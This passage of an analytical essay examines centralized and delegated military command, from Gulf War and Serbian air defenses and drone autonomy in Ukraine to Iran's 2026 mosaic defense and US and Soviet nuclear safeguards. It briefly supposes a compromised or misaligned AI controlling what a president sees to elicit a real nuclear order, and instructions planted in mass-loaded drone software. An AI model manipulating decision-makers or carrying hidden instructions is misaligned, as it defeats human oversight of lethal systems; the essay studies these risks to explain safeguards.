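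In the last four weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired nearly 480 radar-guided missiles, but coalition aircrews judged that only about 15% were guided. Crews launched most of them without using the guidance radars, because a radar that stayed on drew fire. Radar-guided missiles shot down or damaged eight coalition aircraft in the first six days of the war and only five in the rest of it, so they hit at most about one aircraft for every hundred missiles fired in the last four weeks.

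The weapons that depended least on the network did most of the damage. The coalition had 38 aircraft shot down and 48 damaged. Singh attributes 61 of these 86 to guns and heat-seeking missiles, many of them small enough for a soldier to carry. Their share was high partly because the coalition worked hardest to suppress the radar-guided missiles. It could not suppress thousands of guns, so its aircraft flew above their range. Flying higher made bombing less accurate, especially with unguided bombs, so the guns gave their targets some protection even when they shot nothing down.

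Independent gun crews were hard to control. On the first night the guns of Baghdad fired for 50 minutes, at first at random. Saddam Hussein visited the operations center that morning and warned that the enemy would try to make the gunners use up their ammunition. In Kuwait, where communications ran mostly over radio, crews could fire at any time without asking whose aircraft was overhead. Distributed control worked there because Iraq kept its own fighters out of the area the guns defended, which meant giving up the use of part of its air force.

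Iraq's commanders recommended more practice at decentralized work, but they also wrote with some envy of the coalition's complete system of command, control and communications, including the radar aircraft that directed hundreds of others. The coalition ran one of the most tightly coordinated air campaigns in history. Iraq had no way to attack the headquarters that coordinated it, so the campaign's success doesn't show how well the coalition's centralized control would have held up under attack.

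### Surviving and shooting in Syria and Serbia

Nine years before, Syria had lost a missile force much faster. It had moved batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1981, and they largely stayed in place while Israel studied them. On 9 June 1982 Israel sent drones over the valley to make the crews switch on their radars, then destroyed most of the 19 batteries that afternoon without losing an aircraft to them. Over the following days Israeli pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft. Syrian pilots relied on ground controllers to tell them where the enemy was, and Israel jammed the radio links between the pilots and controllers.

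The nineteen batteries were open to a common-mode failure, even though they might look like a distributed system, because all of them stayed put, used similar equipment and reacted to drones in the same way. Iraq's air command studied the battle, as well as the American raid on Libya in 1986, and concluded that an enemy would devote at least a third of its effort to electronic warfare. The forecast was good, but Iraq's air defense network, KARI, was still defeated.

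Serbia's air defenses survived better in 1999. Their crews moved mobile batteries often and turned their radars on only briefly. After 78 days of bombing, NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 batteries of the SA-6, Serbia's main mobile radar-guided missile. But the Serbs fired several hundred missiles and shot down only two piloted NATO aircraft. One was an F-117 stealth aircraft, which the crews detected with an old long-wave radar, according to Singh. They shot it down with an SA-3, a Soviet design from around 1960.

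The habits that protected the batteries also limited how much they fired. Suppose a battery that leaves its radar on all day has a 10% chance of being destroyed each day, and one that uses its radar a tenth of the time has a 1% chance. Over 78 days, the first has almost no chance of surviving, and the second has about a 46% chance. Yet the first provides, on average, ten full days of radar coverage before the enemy destroys it, while the second provides only about five and a half over the whole period.

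These figures are invented, and they leave out a good reason to choose the second battery. The enemy has to plan around it every day because it may survive the whole war. NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet and sent escorts to deal with any radars that came on. Iraq had a similar advantage after losing in 1991. It still had at least 380 Soviet-made missile launchers at the end of the war, and for years it harassed the aircraft that patrolled its no-fly zones.

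Air defense batteries that survive but rarely fire can be enough for a government that wants to keep an enemy cautious, but not for one that needs to protect its power stations immediately. Iran could study these wars before it spread authority among its provincial commands.

A crew that moves every few hours and seldom uses its radio is as hard for its own government to recall as it is for an intruder at headquarters to redirect. Serbia's government never had to test whether it could call off its crews at short notice, because they were defending their own territory against an enemy they could recognize.

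### Suter and the 2007 raid on Syria

The examples so far involve disruption. Reports about an American program called Suter describe the ability to see what an enemy's air defense operators see and to take control of their sensors, which is closer to capture.

On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a site in eastern Syria that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Syria had spent decades building its air defenses, but they didn't engage the jets, which were not stealth aircraft. A month later, ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cited unnamed American aerospace industry officials and retired military officers who indicated that Israel had used technology like Suter. It added that the American version had at least been tested operationally in Iraq and Afghanistan over the previous year, most likely against insurgents' communications.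 The text came from *A Closer Look at Israel's Syria Raid* by Fulghum and Barrie (2007), two journalists at the trade magazine Aviation Week.

That November, the same magazine published a longer account, *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007), with one of the same reporters. American intelligence analysts told the magazine that Israel first attacked a single radar site near the Turkish border, and that almost immediately the whole Syrian radar system went off the air for a period that included the raid. The analysts thought Syria's defenses were vulnerable partly because they were still centralized and relied on dedicated radio links. They also said Israel had penetrated Syrian computer networks. According to industry and military officials, the United States gave some advice beforehand but took no active part.

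Israeli officials would discuss only the general capability. Pinchas Buchris, then director general of the defense ministry, said he had doubted network attack five years earlier, "but we did it," without saying where or against whom.

Israel admitted to the bombing more than a decade later. *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (Heller, 2018) reported the military's first public comment on it. The military also released video and images, according to The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor*. In the military's account, quoted in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018), eight fighters flew in at low altitude. But neither Israel nor the United States has publicly confirmed that anyone used Suter, or something like it, against Syria.

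At least three things could explain why Syria's defenses stayed silent, and more than one may be true. The aircraft may have flown low, which would have hidden them from many ground radars. A retired officer told Fulghum and colleagues that Syria had kept the site so secret that it assigned too few defenses to it. Israel may also have broken into the network. This last explanation has had by far the most attention, but it rests heavily on unnamed sources who spoke to one magazine. Many later summaries draw on the same reporting, so they add less support than independent accounts would. For example, CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, cites an article that Fulghum co-wrote.

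The published details also describe both disruption and capture. Radars going off the air is disruption, which an alert operator would notice at once. An intruder who steers the radars away from the aircraft has captured part of the network, and the operator may see a normal, empty sky. A raid could involve both, at different places or times, but the statement that the whole system went silent is not evidence that anyone was steering it. Syrian commanders might have shut some radars down themselves.

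If the capture did happen, it was narrow, since the reports describe control of Syria's sensors and none describes an outsider firing its missiles. Control of the sensors would still be enough to make many batteries useless at once, provided their crews believed the common picture and had no other way to check it. Iraq also had 610 visual observation posts, and an intruder in its computers could not have altered what the observers there saw.

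### Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, electronic attacks disrupt the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies use large numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer by radio from some kilometers away while watching video from the drone. Jamming breaks the control signal or the video, often on the final approach, when the drone is low and close to a jammer that protects the target. A drone that depends on its pilot may then crash or drift off course.

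Drone builders on both sides have responded to jamming in two main ways. Some drones trail a thin fiber-optic cable that carries the video and the commands. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control, though the cable can snag and its length limits the drone's range. Other drones have software that does part of the pilot's job. Most commonly, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the signal is lost. Some longer-range drones also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, because jamming blocks satellite navigation too.

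Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones, which were launched from trucks deep inside Russia and flown remotely by people. When some of the drones lost their signal, the SBU said, onboard AI took over and followed a route planned in advance. By this account, people chose the targets beforehand, and the drones were allowed to finish the attack if they lost contact with their operators. The account is the attacker's own and describes a successful operation, but it fits what drone builders had been working toward.

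In the terms used for armies, the drone has pre-delegated authority. The arrangements differ in who can still reach the machine once it is in the air:

| How the drone is controlled | Effect of jamming the control link | Command channel open to a hijacker | Can the pilot call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By radio all the way | Pilot loses control | The radio link | Yes, while the link works |
| Through a fiber-optic cable | None | The cable or the pilot's station | Yes, until the cable breaks |
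| By radio, then by onboard software | None after the software takes over | None if the drone then ignores the radio | No, if the drone then ignores the radio |
| By onboard software from launch, with no receiver | None, because there is no link | None | No |

The last two columns change together for drones with radios, which face the same trade-off as any system with a recall channel. A drone that stops accepting radio commands is safe from a hijacker's commands, but its pilot can't stop it when a target turns out to be an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. Encryption helps against impostors but not against jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the signal. Fiber avoids the trade-off, which may be why it spread so quickly even though it shortens the drone's range and looks like a step backwards.

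A designer who keeps the radio still has to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 80 of them. If drones that lose contact turn back, only 20 reach their targets, and the enemy can defend itself by jamming alone. If they are programmed to continue instead, all 100 fly on, but only the 20 still in contact will stop if the commander learns two minutes later that the target is wrong. Restricting the radio channel to stop orders would prevent a hijacker from redirecting the drones, but it does not solve this problem, because jamming blocks stop orders too.

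Armies under heavy jamming have an obvious reason to choose "carry on" as the rule for drones that lose contact. When a small drone is a few hundred meters from a tank, nobody can recall it for the last few seconds, and only one small warhead is beyond anyone's control. The same rule is much more dangerous in a machine that can search a wide area for targets for hours, because in that time the battlefield can change and the commander can change their mind. Pilots still choose the targets for most drones. How long that lasts will probably depend on how much of each flight jamming prevents them from supervising.

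A drone without a command channel can still be misled. Iraqi gunners fired at decoys in 1991 although nobody had broken into their communications, and software that recognizes tanks can make the same mistake with a wooden one. A decoy usually wastes one drone at a time, but a manufacturer may load the same software onto thousands of drones before they leave the factory. Every one of them would then have any hidden fault or deliberately planted instruction in that software, and no jammer or pilot could reach the drones in flight to correct it.

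## Iran's provincial commands in the 2026 war

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or the Guards, protects Iran's clerical government and exists alongside the regular army. It spent about 20 years preparing its units, including whole headquarters, to fight on if an enemy killed their leaders and cut them off from Tehran, much as some drones carry on after losing their pilots. The war with the United States and Israel tested those preparations in 2026.

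### How the mosaic defense was meant to work

The Guards announced the mosaic defense in 2005. Its main author was General Mohammad Jafari, who ran their strategy center at the time. According to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, the planners drew on American operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) gives most weight to Iraq, whose army collapsed about 26 days after the 2003 invasion began. The army's command depended on Baghdad and on Saddam Hussein personally, and organized resistance dissolved once the Americans struck the center and cut its communications.

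The Guards reorganized into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces. Each has its own headquarters, intelligence service and weapons stocks, and can call up local members of the Basij, a volunteer militia. A commander who loses contact with Tehran already has the authority to act on general instructions issued in advance. Mohan adds that senior posts have several successors named beforehand.

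An Iranian commander who is cut off has only the last instructions he received, however much the war has changed since. Analysts have compared this arrangement to the German army's mission tactics, but it differs because Moltke's subordinates could expect a new mission once the old one no longer made sense.

Jafari designed the system to defeat a land invasion. Small groups would stay behind as the enemy advanced and attack its supply lines, while other units drew the enemy into the cities. Connell warned years before the war that decentralizing command could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf. Mohan found no strong public evidence that Iran had ever exercised all 31 commands together.

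The doctrine may not have covered Iran's missiles, although many accounts suggest it did. Mohan writes that each provincial command has its own missiles and drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the mosaic defense as a decentralization of the Guards' ground forces, but the long-range missiles belong to a separate branch, the Aerospace Force. To Vima's *U.S. and Israel Have Pounded but Not Eliminated Iran's Missile Threat* mentions independent missile commands around the country, but these may not be the provincial commands. Missile crews evidently had some delegated authority in 2026, but it may not have come from Jafari's plan.

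### The rate of fire after 28 February

Air strikes that began on 28 February 2026 killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on all matters of state, and the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Iran still fired at Israel, American bases and its Gulf neighbors. By the fourth day it had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

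The launch rate then fell steeply. On 4 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that ballistic missile launches were down 86% from the first day and drone launches down 73%, according to the Department of War. But Iran kept firing, and *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 2,181 ballistic missiles and 5,156 drones by 10 April, just after a ceasefire.

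Together, these counts imply an average of about 125 missiles and 500 drones a day in the first four days, and about 47 missiles and 88 drones a day over the next five weeks. These averages are rough because the two totals come from different sources.

### Delegation, buried stocks and mobile launchers

An outside observer cannot tell from the fall in launches whether crews had lost their launchers, had lost their headquarters or were saving their missiles. Park allows for all three explanations. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, wondered in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether the early decline reflected a lack of capacity or a strategy.

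The timing of launches is more informative, because someone has to set a common time for a large simultaneous raid. Ralph Savelsberg of the Netherlands Defence Academy writes in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026) that Iran launched no large salvos after the first two days. He thinks the loss of leaders may have left the Guards unable to coordinate such salvos, though Iran may also have wanted its missiles to last. Either way, the smaller salvos weakened Iran's attacks, because dozens of missiles at once are harder to track and intercept than a few. Israel intercepted almost 90% of the 650 medium-range missiles fired at it.

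Delegation is most useful for explaining the first days of the war. Iran fired fastest just after its leaders died, which would have been difficult if every crew had waited for a new order from Tehran. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues that the attacks followed a plan, because Iran hit several Gulf states within hours. The attacks could have been both planned and delegated. If Tehran gave its units a plan before the war, they could have carried it out without further contact, though Tehran would still have chosen the targets.

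Weapons that survived the bombing explain more about why the war lasted. *Inside Iran's underground missile cities battered but still firing* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites residents who said that crews at a missile base buried in the granite near Yazd kept firing through 40 days of air strikes. Experts quoted in *Military Briefing*, a Financial Times article republished by JINSA, thought that most of the fire came from mobile launchers rather than fixed positions in the bunkers. Crews could wait until no aircraft were near, and by late March each missile command needed to fire only one or two missiles a day to maintain the national rate.

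The launchers were also the weak point. Mauro Gilli, a professor in Berlin, said in The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) that missiles become useless if you destroy the launchers. Israel said it had disabled 70% of them by the sixteenth day, while Savelsberg thought in May that roughly half might have survived. The estimates may differ partly because Israel counted launchers trapped behind blocked tunnel entrances as disabled, even though crews might get them out again.

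Iran already had the mosaic defense in June 2025, when Israel killed many of its senior commanders at the start of a 12-day war. Iranian salvos became less coordinated as that war went on. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) attributes this partly to the commanders' deaths, and argues that Iran put the doctrine fully into effect only in 2026, after learning from the earlier war and watching American forces gather. If this is right, having 31 headquarters was not enough in 2025, because their staff also needed to know what to do when no orders came. But the salvos also lost their coordination within two days in 2026. The clearer difference is that Iran kept firing for much longer in 2026 and at many more countries.

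### The strikes on Oman and other neighbors

Oman had mediated nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. On 1 March, two Iranian drones reached its port of Duqm. One hit workers' housing and injured a person, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera the same day that what happened in Oman "was not our choice." Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) interprets his remarks to mean that autonomous units had made a mistake and that Tehran could not reach them directly.

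On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to neighboring countries and said the armed forces had been "leaderless and had to act independently" (MIA, *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries*, 2026). The three-member interim leadership council, on which he sat, had ordered the forces to stop attacking neighboring countries unless attacks on Iran came from there. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that missiles and drones were still flying toward the Gulf states as he apologized. Park's figures show that attacks on Saudi Arabia, few at first, increased after 6 March, the seventh day of the war and the day the council met.

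Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to say that Iran's military units were isolated, because it let him keep Oman as an intermediary without admitting that Iran had bombed it on purpose. In the same interview, he said that the leadership had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which suggests that it could reach at least some of them. The targets in Saudi Arabia also seem to have been chosen deliberately. Over three weeks, nearly 70% of the missiles and drones that the Saudis reported intercepting were heading for the oil-rich Eastern Province or for particular oil sites. However, instructions written before the war could have listed those places.

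*Iran risks its most valuable Arab partner over Hormuz* (Sinaiee, 2026) reports that the Guards openly claimed a "heavy and surprise attack" on Duqm in July. The claim shows that the Guards came to regard the port as worth hitting, but it is not proof of who ordered the drone attack in March, because talks with Oman over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz had collapsed by July.

A third possibility is that the generals received the president's order and ignored it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Guards had answered only to Khamenei and appeared to be picking their own targets. In April, Iranian opposition media said Pezeshkian had accused two senior commanders of "unilaterally" escalating the strikes on Gulf states, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a U.S. research group. One was Ahmad Vahidi, who had taken over the Guards when Pakpour died. If this account is right, better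 communications would not have helped Pezeshkian, because the Guards accepted only Khamenei's authority and Khamenei was dead.

Other incidents are harder to attribute. NATO member Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. Such strikes could have resulted from a local commander's decision, an order from Tehran or a navigation error, and outsiders had no reliable way to tell which.

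### The April ceasefire as a test of recall

The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 7 April. The United States seems to have called back at least one B-52 bomber, which returned to England with its weapons still under its wings, as TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* reports. On 8 April, after the truce had begun, Iran fired 155 missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, slightly more than its daily average over the previous five weeks. On 9 April it launched 14 drones.

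Pete Hegseth, the U.S. secretary of war, said Iran should find a way to get a "carrier pigeon" to its troops in remote places. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the fire stopped for a time after the announcement and then appeared to start again. Slow communication could explain a day's delay in stopping, but crews who had not heard the news would have had no reason to pause. Iran's state broadcaster said the strikes on the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait were a response to an attack on oil facilities on Iran's Lavan Island.

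Cicurel and colleagues think the firing probably resulted from both damaged command and a wish to put pressure on the talks. The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026) leaves open whether decentralized command or groups within the Guards that opposed the truce were responsible. The fall from 155 to 14 still suggests that most crews received an order to stop within about a day and obeyed it. Others may not have received the order or been persuaded by it, and Savelsberg wrote in May that the fire toward Iran's neighbors had never truly stopped.

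### How much of a center survived

In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, said that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders, but that this "still requires command and control infrastructure of some kind." He said missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers, because an enemy would intercept radios and cell phones, and that there were reports of a military fiber-optic network. The article also quotes the view that someone with an overall picture of the damage was calling units to tell them to "respond in kind." A provincial commander with no link to the rest of the country could not have known which refinery or airport attack to retaliate for.

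Araghchi gave a different explanation later in March, when he told Al Jazeera that the political system had "immediately provided a replacement" for the dead leader. His earlier remarks had described units operating without central command. Both accounts could be true, in different weeks or in different parts of the force. The Institute for the Study of War says that Vahidi led the Guards from 28 February and oversaw their missile and drone attacks, so central command may have been absent for days rather than for the whole war.

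By August, after war with the United States had resumed, Iran was centralizing authority again. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told the chief of the general staff to finish merging the general staff with the headquarters that runs wartime operations, which his father had separated from it in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the regime wanted faster decisions and better coordination between the Guards and the regular army, which the killing of commanders in both wars had probably damaged. It also describes a small circle of Guards officers, including Jafari, as dominating decisions. These are outsiders' judgments about a secretive government, but the merger suggests that Iran's leaders did not consider provincial autonomy sufficient.

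### What an intruder could have seized

The attackers disrupted Iran's command by killing its leaders and, by Caine's count, destroying more than 2,000 command and control nodes. Nobody is known to have tried to seize it, so any conclusion about capture drawn from the war is an inference. In the first week of March, an intruder who took over a headquarters in Tehran probably could not have turned the whole force on a new target, because many units were not waiting for orders. The intruder probably could not have stopped the whole force either, and neither could the Iranian government.

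This inference is weaker for April. By then someone could apparently halt most of the firing in about a day, through a channel that an intruder might also have used.

Delegation also made the period before the war more important to anyone trying to take control of the commands. If all 31 worked from the same general instructions, someone who altered those instructions in advance could have influenced every command at once, and Tehran could not have corrected the units it later lost touch with. The shared instructions would have exposed otherwise separate commands to a common-mode failure.

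An intruder who captured a single province would have held only about 3% of the commands, but could have made a new enemy for Iran by firing a few missiles at Turkey. Tehran would have had trouble both stopping the province and convincing Turkey that it had not ordered the attack.

The merged headquarters may give an intruder wider reach than any headquarters did in March. Mojtaba Khamenei's absence from public view has also made it harder to know who is using that reach. As of July, he had not appeared in public since the war began and had communicated only in writing, according to Iran International, Sinaiee's outlet. Officers who receive a written order in his name have to trust whoever delivers it. The Institute for the Study of War could not confirm that he had made the August appointments himself.

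## Nuclear command and control

A government cannot give its nuclear forces as much freedom as Iran's provincial commands had in March 2026, because one missile fired on mistaken instructions could destroy a city. It also cannot depend on a single headquarters, because an enemy who destroyed it might escape retaliation. Nuclear planners have worked on this problem for seventy years, and their systems have had enough failures to show which safeguards work.

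### Always and never

American planners want nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders their use and never to work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the always/never rule. The Pentagon calls the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. Commanders can call back bombers sent by mistake, but they cannot stop a land-based missile after launch.

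A planner who cared only about guaranteeing retaliation would give many people the ability to launch, spread them out, and let them launch without orders from the capital. One who cared only about preventing accidental or unauthorized launches would keep the codes in a few hands, require several people to agree, and keep every weapon locked until the center released it. Retaliation is therefore more certain when more people can launch on their own, but accidents and mutinies are less likely when several people can each block a launch.

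The US Air Force's Minuteman missiles combine centralized and distributed control. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centers, each with two officers on duty. Normally two centers must send the launch command, and officers at another center can cancel a command they did not expect.

To see how the number of centers affects risk, suppose each has a 1% chance of sending a launch command without a valid order and a 50% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the power to cancel.

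| Centers that must agree | Chance of a launch without a valid order | Chance that enough centers survive to launch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 20 | 97% |
| Two | 1 in 1,000 | 81% |
| Three | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |

Requiring a second center makes an improper launch about fifty times less likely but reduces reliability by 16 percentage points. Requiring more than two centers reduces reliability much more. The safety figures depend on the crews making errors independently. If a convincing forged order reached all five centers, all five crews might obey it, even if they were loyal.

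### What each safeguard stops

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The lock is part of the weapon or its delivery system, and nobody can arm the weapon without the code. Most US nuclear weapons now have one. Hays writes that the designers meant the locks to slow the process down and leave time for human oversight. The details of modern locks are secret.

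The armed services did not always welcome locks that required a code from higher command. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that for years the Air Force used a missile unlock code that every crew knew, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy's missile submarines, which are hard to reach at sea, did not need a code from shore to launch until the 1990s.

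The two-person rule requires two authorized people to each confirm an order and act on it. The military also splits knowledge so that no one person knows enough to arm or launch a weapon. Crews receive orders as short encrypted messages and check them against sealed codes they already hold. This check can detect a forged order, but not a bad order from someone authorized to give it. Signed messages in the generals' problem have the same limitation.

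The U.S. president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card with identification codes. Senior officials and military officers would normally advise the president in a conference, but the president doesn't need their agreement.

| Safeguard | Against outsiders | Against insiders below the president | Against the president |
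|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Strong, if the codes stay secret | Strong, for anyone without the codes | None |
| Two-person rule | Some | Strong, unless two people collude | None |
| Authenticated orders | Strong against forgeries | Weak against people who control genuine codes | None |
| Separate launch crews | Some | Strong, unless several crews collude | Weak, since all have a duty to obey a lawful order |
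| Sole authority | None by itself | Denies generals the right to start a nuclear war | None |

The last column is nearly empty because sole authority was meant to address a different danger, that the president would lose control of nuclear weapons to the military. Hays writes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers at times felt this was happening. Later reforms strengthened the president's control over the generals but did little to restrain the president, so what Torges calls soundness of command is weak.

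Officers can refuse an illegal order, but an order to use nuclear weapons may not be clearly illegal. James Schlesinger, defense secretary during Richard Nixon's last months in office, later said he had told the military to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Accounts differ about what he did. If he gave such an instruction, it was an improvised check with doubtful legal force.

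None of these safeguards tests whether the president had good reason to give an order. A compromised or misaligned AI that controlled what the president saw would not need codes if it could persuade the president to issue a real order.

### Preparing for a destroyed center

During the Cold War, both superpowers feared that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before they could order a response. The United States responded in part by authorizing a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the country or their forces came under attack and there was no time to get a decision from the president. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower approved this pre-delegation in 1957 and that the commanders had written instructions by the end of 1959.

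In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left in place the arrangement that allowed this, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964. Under the plans Johnson inherited, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders' orders could have led to full nuclear strikes on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or one of the two countries had no part in the war. Johnson's administration narrowed these instructions in 1968.

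The public record is much thinner after that. Blair and others believed some pre-delegation lasted into the 1980s, but the government has not released the documents that would settle it. The United States did keep backup command posts. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force always had at least one aircraft in the air with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters on the ground was lost. Hays says the officer aboard today's version, with a staff of about 20, can direct nuclear operations if the ground centers stop working. The rules for handing over that authority are classified.

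Each new British prime minister writes letters to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. Its main parts were a deep bunker with a few duty officers, sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If the officers then lost contact with the leadership and the sensors registered nuclear explosions, the officers could launch the rockets. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, whose crews might be dead.

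A full-scale test in November 1984 showed that a command rocket could trigger the launch of another missile. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. How much Perimeter could do without people remains disputed. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but former officials interviewed after the Cold War contradicted one another. Perimeter's current condition and degree of automation are not publicly known.

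Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war by mistake less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. His argument is persuasive as long as the people in the bunker can recognize a false alarm. But like any backup headquarters with wide reach, Perimeter gives an attacker one more place to seize, at a time when no superior can countermand an order. The American airborne command post has the same drawback.

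Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union found a way to guarantee retaliation without trusting people it could no longer reach. Under Eisenhower's instructions, any of several commanders could misjudge the situation. Under Perimeter, a few officers in a bunker were supposed to judge it for the whole country, using sensor data and the loss of telephone contact as evidence.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

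On 9 November 1979, screens at several American headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training program simulating one had got into the live warning computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the radar sites and satellite operators, who had seen no missiles, and judged the warning false within about six minutes. Hays notes that the threat assessment conference, the call at which officers evaluate a warning, never escalated to the missile attack conference that would have prepared a response.

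In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false warnings twice in four days. The screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles shown kept changing and did not match the numbers at other headquarters, and the sensors had again detected no missiles. The chip was in equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other headquarters, so one cheap part could alarm several of them at once.

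The Soviet case involved fewer checks. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite center near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

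Petrov could not launch anything himself, though he is sometimes credited with saving the world single-handed. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm it. But radar could only have detected missiles some minutes later. Waiting that long would have used up much of the time they had to decide, and a confident report from Petrov would have made it harder for them to wait.

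In all three cases people had another source of information and time to consult it. The US Defense Department later made it a rule that a credible warning should come from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites that see a missile's exhaust and radars that track the missile. The United States also separated NORAD, which assessed attacks, from Strategic Air Command, which would carry out a response, so a fault in the warning computers could alarm Strategic Air Command but could not launch its missiles.

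All three false warnings were accidents rather than attacks on the warning system. Nobody had designed the errors to be believable, and they included numbers that jumped about and an attack of only five missiles. An intruder who wanted officers to believe a false warning would try to avoid such oddities. These cases are therefore better evidence of how people handle accidents than of how they would handle deliberate deception.

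### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, the five launch centers of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for most of an hour. That was a ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly seated computer part in one launch center, which disrupted the communication line that all five centers shared. The crews took that center off the line and regained contact. Investigators found no sign of sabotage.

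One of the five centers stayed on the line but sent signals at the wrong time, which cut off the other four. Separate crews and bunkers had seemed ample protection against the loss of any one center, but the designers had prepared only for a center to go silent. This was a small, accidental case of the failure Lamport and colleagues warned about when they distinguished a computer that misbehaves from one that stops.

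The backups did more to ensure that the missiles could be launched when ordered than to prevent an unauthorized launch. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft, using the system that Hays describes as removing single points of failure from the chain of command. It also sent security teams to the silos to check that nothing was wrong. But while the line was down, the crews could not monitor their missiles or cancel a launch command. Blair thought this was the most alarming part of the incident, because the crews could not have seen or stopped someone who tried to launch. There is no evidence that anyone tried, and such a person would still have had to defeat the codes.

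Guards at a silo are a limited form of manual fallback. They can report that a missile is still there and that nobody has broken in. The aircraft restored the president's ability to use the squadron, which the guards could not have done.

### Replacing old, isolated equipment

Much of the American nuclear command system dates from the Cold War and uses analog equipment, which the Pentagon is now replacing with digital equipment and software. Hays writes that the old designs reduce exposure to some modern cyberattacks. An intruder on the internet cannot reach a machine with no network connection, and few people still know how the oldest machines work. Hays adds that the risk grows where old equipment connects to new.

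This protection was partial and largely accidental. It did not prevent the failures caused by the training program in 1979, the chip in 1980 or the computer part in 2010, all of which were already inside the system. Isolated equipment also wears out, and spare parts and trained technicians become hard to find. No outsider has been publicly reported to have captured any part of the system, but this is weak evidence of safety because governments would have strong reasons to keep such an incident secret.

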